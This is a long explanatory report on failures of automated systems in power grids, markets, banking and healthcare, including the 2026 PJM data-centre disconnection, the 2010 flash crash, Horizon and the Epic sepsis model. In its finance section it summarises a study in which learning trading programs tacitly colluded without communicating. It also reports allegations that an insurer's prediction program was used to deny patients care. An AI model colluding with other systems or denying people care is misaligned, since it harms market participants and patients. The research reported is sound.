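The figures for the 2026 event do not yet agree. On the day, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported a loss of more than 3,000 MW. PJM later put the drop at about 3,800 MW and, by November, at nearly 3,900 MW. Dominion's figures for the two waves add up to 4,069 MW. Dominion also timed the second wave at 7:57:40, almost a minute after PJM's data show demand at its lowest. The claim that high voltage caused the second group to disconnect depends on the order of events, so the final review needs to reconcile the two timelines.

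It also needs to establish why the first group disconnected. The repeated faults fit the counting rule that NERC found in 2024, but PJM has said only that the cause probably lay in the data centres' ride-through, their ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance.

The direct harm was slight. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well inside the 30-minute standard, and residents reported flickering lights and noisy refrigerators. The frequency reached 60.092 Hz, a small deviation that is consistent with the formula for a grid this large. Future events are a greater concern because PJM has about 10 GW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. If the same share of 40 GW disconnected together, the loss would be about 15 GW. This is a crude extrapolation, since new sites may be more spread out or have better settings.

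Both cases involved fixed-rule automation. AI was involved only as part of the load, and nobody has published how much of the electricity was running AI rather than websites, storage and other computing. A site of ordinary servers with the same backup equipment would have disconnected at the same moment.

### Rules for staying connected

Wind and solar plants had the same problem earlier. POWER Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025* (2026) cites a NERC finding that more than 15,000 MW of generation had unexpectedly dropped out in ten major events since 2016. Two-thirds of the generator owners were using protection settings that limited ride-through. PJM had adopted voluntary guidelines for these plants in 2019, so this record gives little confidence that voluntary rules would work for data centres.

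The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US power transmission, made a similar point on 16 July 2026, six days before the larger Virginia event, when it ordered NERC to write enforceable standards by the end of the year. In the order, which PJM quotes, FERC said that voluntary timelines offered too little certainty. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards that passed NERC's final ballot in October would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. The standards cover connection requirements and technical data, but NERC does not expect to set minimum ride-through requirements until 2027.

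PJM is trying to move faster. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM both sent proposals to FERC in November. PJM (2026) wants its ride-through rule to take effect on 16 January 2027 for sites of 50 MW or more. New sites would have to show that they comply before connecting, and existing sites would have a year to do so.

Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, set out the September version of PJM's limits:

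1. While the voltage is in its normal range, a site keeps drawing the same power as before.
2. During a moderate dip, it may reduce its power in proportion to the voltage.
3. During a deep dip, it may reduce its power as much as it needs to, and cooling equipment may disconnect if the voltage falls below 35% of normal.
4. Within two seconds of the voltage's recovery, it must be back above 90% of its earlier power.
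5. It must stay connected at any frequency from 58.8 to 61.2 Hz for as long as that lasts.

Frequency stayed well within its limits during the July 2026 event, so the voltage rules matter most here. PJM says the effect on the grid would have been smaller if the data centres had followed those rules.

Local utilities have very different requirements for repeated voltage dips. Dominion requires large sites to withstand at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which is almost exactly what happened in 2024. American Electric Power, another utility in PJM's territory, requires them to withstand at least two voltage excursions in a row. A data centre that disconnects at the third dip could therefore meet American Electric Power's requirement but not Dominion's.

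Data centre owners have reasons to resist staying connected during voltage dips. Under a common industry standard, computer equipment need only survive a total loss of voltage for about 20 milliseconds, less than half as long as the shortest dip in 2024. Data centres therefore have to use batteries at times, and these hold only enough energy for short interruptions. Going back to an unstable grid too soon could drain them or interrupt customers' services. The owner would bear that loss, while everyone on the grid would benefit from the data centre staying connected. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centres in the July event, however, that "they should not disconnect from the grid", because the line's protection had cleared the fault normally.

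The hardest question is what to require of older sites. A rotary system that needs manual switching can't return to the grid in two seconds without new controls, and perhaps new equipment. Texas has largely exempted sites that were already running or approved to connect by 14 November 2025, as well as some with signed agreements. According to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*, NERC's draft paper recommends the Texas measures as a baseline for the rest of the country. PJM's plan is stricter on older sites, with some reason, since its existing sites have already disconnected from the grid together.

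### Where utilities use AI

No published investigation has attributed a blackout to a machine-learning model controlling a grid. POWER Magazine sorted 15 major blackouts of 2025 into seven categories of cause, including extreme weather, failed equipment and malfunctioning protection systems, and none of them is AI.

Conventional automation could cause national blackouts by itself. In February 2025, a communication failure at a Chilean substation disabled protection functions and disconnected the country's main north–south line, leaving 98% of the population without power. That September, a false signal of overheated steam shut down Cuba's largest generating unit, and the whole national grid then collapsed. The Cuban system had the same weakness as the 737 MAX, an automatic response to one bad reading, but ten million people depended on the grid.

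Relays have to act within milliseconds and in a way that engineers can test in advance, which favours simple written rules over learned models. Utilities mostly use learned models for work that doesn't directly operate switches, such as forecasting demand and the output of wind and solar farms, finding overgrown trees and damaged parts in photographs of lines, and predicting which equipment will fail. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator was preparing to test generative AI that reads and analyses reports of equipment outages. AI products may depend on the grid more than it depends on them. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco stalled Waymo's robotaxis.

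The absence of AI blackouts is therefore weak evidence about how safe a learned model would be with direct control of a grid, because models have had so little of that control. It is also weaker evidence about advisory models than it seems, because an inquiry can miss a model's contribution. Suppose a model underestimates how much solar power will arrive at noon, and operators schedule too few power stations that can hold the voltage down. If the grid then fails, investigators will find a shortage of voltage control, but they will trace it to the forecast only if someone asks why those stations were not running.

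## Markets and banks: fast losses and slow injustices

Failures in automated trading can cascade as they do in a power grid, but unlike a blackout, a trade can be cancelled afterwards by the exchange. This is one reason the most dramatic market failures did little lasting damage. An accounting system used in British post offices did far more harm to individuals, because for years managers and courts believed its figures over the people who disputed them.

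### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4% on the day, fell another 5 to 6% in a few minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, reconstructed the afternoon's events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Investors were nervous about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. the standing orders to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it held. The regulators did not name the company, but according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), many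 people blamed Waddell & Reed.

The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it sold. This rule makes sense only if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when the same contracts keep changing hands. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 900. If trading firms then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the program sells 4,500, even though no new investor wants to buy.

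High-frequency traders apparently bought many of the first contracts and soon wanted to sell them. These firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they avoid holding much for long.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to cut their holdings, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
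| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices soon start to recover |
| 2:51 | The sell program finishes |

Just before the pause, orders to buy the E-mini had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The program sold all its contracts in about 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many, using several methods, some of which took account of price and time.

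A second crisis then followed in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell used software that stopped trading when prices moved too far. This safeguard made sense for each firm, but the software responded to the same falling prices, so many buyers left at once, much as Spanish generators disconnected at similar voltages. For some shares, the only remaining prices were "stub quotes", placeholders as low as a penny or as high as $100,000 that dealers post to meet a duty to quote at all times. Automatic orders to sell when a price falls to a set level kept arriving, and some went through at those prices.

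Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges cancelled all of them that evening. Less extreme trades stood, so someone whose shares sold at half their 2:40 price still lost the money.

### Who caused it?

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, disputed the importance of the sell program. It said the program accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall and did more than half its selling while prices were rising.

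The regulators' figures are compatible with this. The program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts, or 47%, by the time the market hit bottom. The regulators also separated traders who wanted to change their holdings from those merely passing contracts along. Between 2:32 and 2:45, net sellers in the first group sold more than 80,000 contracts, while net buyers bought only about 50,000, a gap of about 30,000. The program's 35,000 sales exceeded that gap. They look small beside total volume because volume counts a contract each time it changes hands.

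*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined exchange records that identified the account behind each trade. It concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When a price was about to move, these firms sped up the move by taking the last contracts available at the old price before slower traders could.

US authorities also blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader who admitted to "spoofing" on the day of the crash. He placed large orders that he meant to cancel, so that others would think many people wanted to sell. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the orders from his main program made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time.

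Sarao's spoof orders may have helped to scare off buyers, but they were gone a minute before the 3% fall began. He also manipulated the same market on at least 11 other days without a comparable crash. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) supported the regulators' original account and called it "highly unlikely" that the spoofing was the cause, according to *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. The British judge who heard the extradition case likewise said nobody could blame the crash wholly or mostly on Sarao (Fortune, 2016). An American court sentenced him in 2020 to a year of home detention (*Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, Los Angeles Times, 2020).

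The 2010 flash crash is incident 28 in the AI Incident Database, which files Nautilus' *Why the Cause of the 2010 Stock Market Flash Crash Really Matters* (2015) under it. It is classified here as fixed-rule automation because the sell program followed a one-line rule a person had chosen.

### Knight Capital: $10 million a minute

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in listed US shares, sent millions of orders that nobody wanted. It lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading, or some $10 million a minute. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the error back nine years:

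1. Knight's software split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one way of doing this, called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. A counter had told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and Knight had no rule that a second person should check.
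4. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg, which had no working counter to stop it.

The eighth server and later others turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 for each order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

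From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Then its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made Power Peg run on those too.

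Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that fault without considering whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

The loss brought Knight close to bankruptcy, and the SEC fined it $12 million (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got a worse price than they otherwise would have, and others a better one. Knight's system was fixed-rule automation that lacked an essential rule.

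### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one box

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed the amount into the field for number of units instead of the one for value, and created an order for $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority describe what happened to the order.

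A box appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could dismiss most of them together, and did so. Limits that no trader could override stopped $248 billion, and a second system blocked another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm set to sell it in small pieces over the rest of the day.

Citigroup had no limit in London on the total value of such an order, though its New York desk had had one since 2013. London did have a limit of $2 billion per stock, but the order's 349 stocks averaged about $1.3 billion each, so much of it could pass. Citigroup later cut the per-stock limit to $250 million.

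Monitoring also failed. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, its replacements did not respond to 284 alerts, and another team's system filtered out nearly all the notices it should have shown. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 14 minutes. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares outside Britain had briefly fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million and paid fines of about £62 million.

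Only 0.3% of the mistaken order was sold, partly because this algorithm, unlike the one in 2010, spread its sales over a day. Further automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion while the algorithm ran. This case is also labelled fixed-rule automation, although a person entered the wrong number.

### How trading halts work

A trading halt interrupts the feedback between falling prices and automatic selling. During the five-second pause in 2010, the exchange's computers matched no orders, so the price could not fall and set off more sales. Slower investors had time to notice that the E-mini was cheap and place orders to buy. Five seconds is a long time in a market where firms trade thousands of contracts a second. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses like this.

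American markets now have three main layers of protection:

1. Futures exchanges pause a contract briefly if a chain of automatic orders would push its price too far.
2. Stock exchanges refuse trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For the largest companies the band is usually 5% either way. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.
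3. The whole stock market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% it closes for the day.

The price bands grew out of a trial that regulators began within weeks of the flash crash. The market-wide halts already existed in 2010, but their thresholds were too high for that day's fall to trigger them.

Trading halts can backfire if investors rush to sell before a halt begins. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading across the market after a 5% fall and ended it for the day if the fall reached just 7%. The market hit both thresholds that day and again three days later, and regulators then abandoned the rule.

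Trading halts also do little to stop a fall in prices that has a real cause. The American market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, and prices kept falling between halts because investors had good reason to fear the pandemic. The crashes of 2010 and 2022 reversed because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares were falling. Knight's mistake also did not change the companies whose shares it traded, and much of the money it lost went to whoever traded with it.

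A firm's own capital is the other barrier to losses spreading. Knight's shareholders bore its loss because the firm found new investors within days. If it had failed, its creditors could have borne some of the loss, and a larger firm making the same mistake during a banking crisis might have caused other firms to fail. None of the three cases shows whether that would happen.

### Horizon: when the computer's word was enough

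Fujitsu built the Horizon accounting system for Britain's state-owned Post Office, which began installing it in 1999. Branch managers, called subpostmasters and most of them self-employed, entered their sales and cash, and Horizon calculated how much money the branch should have. If the till held less, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference.

Some of these shortfalls did not exist. In one case that later came before the High Court, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a cash delivery of £8,000. The screen seemed to freeze, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts then showed £32,000, leaving an apparent shortfall of £24,000.

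A subpostmaster accused of theft had little chance of proving such an error. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. The Post Office also told many subpostmasters that nobody else had this problem. Thousands paid the supposed debts with their own money, which balanced the books and hid the errors.

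In July 2025, the public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, described the Horizon scandal's harm to people in the first volume of its final report (summarised in Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). Prosecutors charged about 1,000 people. All but 50 to 60 were convicted, and 236 went to prison (City AM, *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*). The inquiry found that the scandal may have caused 13 suicides. Another 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide, and about 10,000 were eligible for compensation (The Independent, *The Post Office scandal in numbers*).

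*Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) gives a lower figure of at least seven suicides. It also describes bankruptcies, broken families and homelessness, which are harder to count than convictions.

Horizon's errors alone would not have put anyone in prison. Williams found that Fujitsu employees knew about the bugs and that Post Office officials at least should have known, yet both organisations maintained that the system's data was accurate. Horizon is labelled ordinary software because it did not choose whom to prosecute, and people acted on its figures at every step.

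It took a generation to correct these injustices. More than 500 subpostmasters sued, and in 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon's errors could have caused the shortfalls. The claimants settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal costs. The Court of Appeal overturned the first large group of convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of passing a law to quash the rest in bulk. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that the law had cleared 611 convictions by early 2026.

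By 31 January 2026 claimants had received about £1.44 billion, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Claims that needed a full assessment took an average of 450 days. Another 174 people had not answered official letters about their convictions, and a lawyer for claimants said trauma and mistrust left many unable to reply. Fujitsu had not yet contributed to the cost.

Police have identified 53 people of interest in the Post Office criminal investigation and interviewed 13 of them. They hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028 but warn that the work could take up to five years longer without more staff, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

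In a market, someone who sees an absurd price can profit by trading against it, and within minutes many people do. Horizon's errors lasted longer because the only people who stood to gain from finding them were those they had impoverished, who had the least access to the evidence. Patients who challenge a health insurer's algorithm can face a similar imbalance.

### TSB: a bank that locked out its customers

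Software can also hurt customers whose records are correct. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers from a system belonging to Lloyds, its former owner, to one built by the technology arm of its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. The data arrived intact, but the new system failed under the load. Up to 1.9 million people could not use their accounts online or by phone, and branches had trouble too. TSB did not return to normal until December.

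The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB, found that the bank had moved all its customers in one weekend before the system was ready. The system ran in two data centres, but some key tests had covered only one. British regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, by which time it had paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

The TSB failure involved ordinary software and harmed many customers, most of them only slightly. The redress comes to about £6 per customer, though people who missed a house purchase or lost savings to fraudsters during the confusion suffered much more. By contrast, payments over Horizon come to roughly £144,000 for each of the 10,000 people eligible. TSB's fault affected one bank, but a fault at a supplier shared by many banks can lock out all their customers.

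### What AI adds

No learned model set off any of the failures above, but banks now use many. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 financial firms in Britain and reported in November 2024 that 75% already used AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of the applications, and the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those that firms named. Only 2% of applications made fully autonomous decisions.

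Regulators worry about many firms relying on the same few models. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a shared weakness could lead many lenders to misjudge the same risks, and that similar trading models could make firms sell the same assets together in a crisis. This would be a common-mode failure that starts a cascade.

In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, listed dependence on a few suppliers and similar market behaviour among its main concerns about AI. In October 2025 it found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring either. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs urged regulators to run stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock. These are warnings about hazards and do not yet describe incidents.

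The same mechanism had already operated in August 2007, when several hedge funds that chose shares with statistical models lost heavily within days, although the wider market barely moved. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo (2007) simulated a typical strategy and inferred that one large fund had probably sold in a hurry. The sales pushed down shares that other funds had bought using similar models, and those funds then had to sell too. A Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30% in a week. This case is labelled "probably learned model" because the funds kept their methods secret.

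Experiments with newer systems give mixed results on herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, gave language models a classic laboratory test. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, and then decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The models followed their own clues more often than human participants had, and copied others less. But they herded when instructed to maximise profit in a setting where copying others was the profitable choice.

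That result is reassuring only about herding caused by copying, because each model in the test had a different clue. If a thousand investors give the same model the same news, they may all sell at once without copying one another.

Collusion may need no intention at all. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several trading programs learned by trial and error. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they came to earn more than competing traders should. They did so in two ways:

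1. In markets with little random trading, each program learned to trade gently, so that prices did not reveal what it knew. If the price moved in a way that suggested a rival was trading harder, it did the same for a while, which made breaking ranks unprofitable.
2. In markets with more random trading, programs sometimes tried trading hard, lost money through bad luck and gave up on it for good. Since all of them learned in the same flawed way, they all ended up trading gently.

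The second route matters more for shared models, because it depends on traders making the same mistake. It would also be hard to prosecute, since laws against collusion usually require an agreement. But the programs were much simpler than commercial ones and traded in an artificial market, so the study shows that such collusion is possible without showing how common it is.

The clearest large corporate loss linked to a learned model is the $304 million charge Zillow took after finding in 2021 that it had paid more for many homes than it could expect to recover. The case counts as "probably learned model" because managers chose how many homes to buy and how far to trust the model's price forecasts. Zillow took months to discover its mistake because houses take that long to sell, and no exchange could halt the purchases or cancel them afterwards.

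## Scores that err quietly across many patients

Patients whom a hospital's software wrongly rates as low risk usually never learn that the rating exists, whereas the subpostmasters wrongly accused on the basis of Horizon data at least knew that the Post Office was relying on a computer.

A model uses a patient's records to produce a score, which estimates a quantity such as the chance of sepsis, next year's medical costs or the number of days needed in a nursing home. The hospital or insurer sets a threshold, and its staff treat patients above it differently from those below it. The estimate can be inaccurate, the threshold can be in the wrong place, or the model can accurately estimate the wrong quantity. Any of these errors can leave a patient with less care, or later care, than a better score would have brought, without a visible event such as a car crash or a market halt.

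### Epic's sepsis model

The best-studied example comes from Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals. Its first sepsis model, released in 2018, scored each patient every 15 minutes. The Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. They set the alert threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

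The model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it. For 1,000 patients, 70 of them with sepsis, that works out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| Not flagged | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only about one alert in eight was right, and staff who get that many false alarms may stop responding. Picking 181 patients at random would have found about 13 of the 70 cases, so the model was only a little better than chance.

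Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. A coin toss gives 0.5. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned partly to predict what doctors already knew. An alert that arrives as the doctor orders antibiotics looks accurate in such a test but doesn't help the patient.

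Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the threshold was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses, and that hospitals had to tune the model before using it. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the 47 patients it missed and would probably have missed more.

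Epic's stronger point was that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, and these are the people an alert can help. But they were only 7% of the sepsis cases, and a study of old records can't show whether an alert would have changed their treatment.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a newer consensus definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With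 thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13 to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, about twice the old version's share.

Most alerts are still false because sepsis is uncommon. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the new test had sepsis. The model caught 25 of them, but it also flagged 17% of the other 959, or about 163 people. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results at a Massachusetts hospital group that ran the new version without showing staff the scores. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, 11% of alerts were correct. Sepsis affected 1.2% to 2.9% of visits, depending on which of three standard definitions was used, so the number of missed patients also depends partly on the definition.

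Results also vary a lot between hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one of the four health systems and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss far more patients than it expected. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83 in outside tests of version 1. The University of Michigan reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it.

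### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Many American health systems use a score to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help, such as closer follow-up. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score of this kind and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, or by about 288 places in a programme of 1,000.

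The score predicted costs, which its designers used as a stand-in for medical need. Cost is convenient because it sums up many kinds of care in one number. Many data sets also already include it, as Obermeyer told Scientific American in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on other patients who were equally ill.

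Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly, and their care will cost $10,000 next year. The other struggles to get appointments, and their care will cost $5,000. If a program gives extra help to patients with predicted costs above $8,000, a model that predicts both costs exactly will select only the person who already gets more care.

SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study, stresses that the real algorithm predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients, as its designers intended. Checking its predictions against later bills would therefore have confirmed that it worked. The researchers found the problem only by comparing the scores with the patients' health, which the model did not predict.

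Such a case can still be an AI incident under the OECD's definition, which doesn't require a malfunction. Its label here is "learned model". The 46.5% figure describes who a fairer rule would have selected, so it doesn't show how many people became sicker or died because they were left out.

### Insurers and nH Predict

A score can also influence when an insurer stops paying. UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans. These are private insurance plans that the US government funds, mainly for older people. A naviHealth program called nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database.

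Families of former patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The suit alleges that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict, in place of doctors, to deny care. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

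The suit's most quoted figure is a "90% error rate". According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, the figure comes from an allegation that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. The suit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would produce 200 appeals and 180 reversals. We can't infer from those reversals how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal.

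Federal inspectors have since published firmer numbers on a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a skilled nursing facility at all. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers 19 insurers, which denied 12% of requests in June 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Of every 1,000 denials, the insurers reversed about 171, upheld 9 and never reconsidered 820. The inspectors concluded that some patients had at first been refused care they needed. Based on these figures, the share of wrong denials could lie almost anywhere from 17% to 99%. Independent doctors could narrow that range by reviewing a random sample of unappealed denials.

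NaviHealth handled half of all the requests, with a denial rate of 14% and a reversal rate of 97%. The inspectors' summary does not mention nH Predict. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation. According to a sworn statement in the lawsuit, naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either, so a high denial rate is not necessarily due to the program.

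A Senate report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the program nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, it is impossible to tell from the rise alone which was responsible.

No court has yet ruled on what nH Predict did. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how it developed and used the program, but not the source code. It postponed the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families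 have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The provisional label is "probably learned model", assuming the program influenced the denials at all. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

### Do hospital scores save lives?

A score that predicts well can change nothing if staff ignore it or already know what it predicts, and one that predicts only moderately well can still help. To find out whether a score helps, researchers need to compare patients whose staff see it with similar patients whose staff don't.

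The most encouraging large trial tested CONCERN, a machine-learning model. Nurses check on a patient more often when something worries them, even before the vital signs change. CONCERN uses the timing and frequency of those checks, taken from nurses' records, to give the whole care team an hourly risk score, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the score or continue as usual. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the score, compared with 0.95% in the others. That is one death avoided for every 250 patients. Because the trial randomised units rather than patients, it provides less independent evidence than 60,000 separately randomised admissions would, but it is much better evidence than any accuracy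 figure.

A second trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), covered 15,965 hospital patients. A model analyzed their heart tracings and warned doctors about those at high risk of death. The trial met its main goal of reducing deaths, and the benefit was concentrated in the high-risk group, as expected if the warnings were responsible.

Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found only nine studies that compared AI advice in live use with ordinary care. The systems consistently improved the process of care, for example by getting antibiotics to patients sooner. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised. The one trial of a large language model found no improvement in doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

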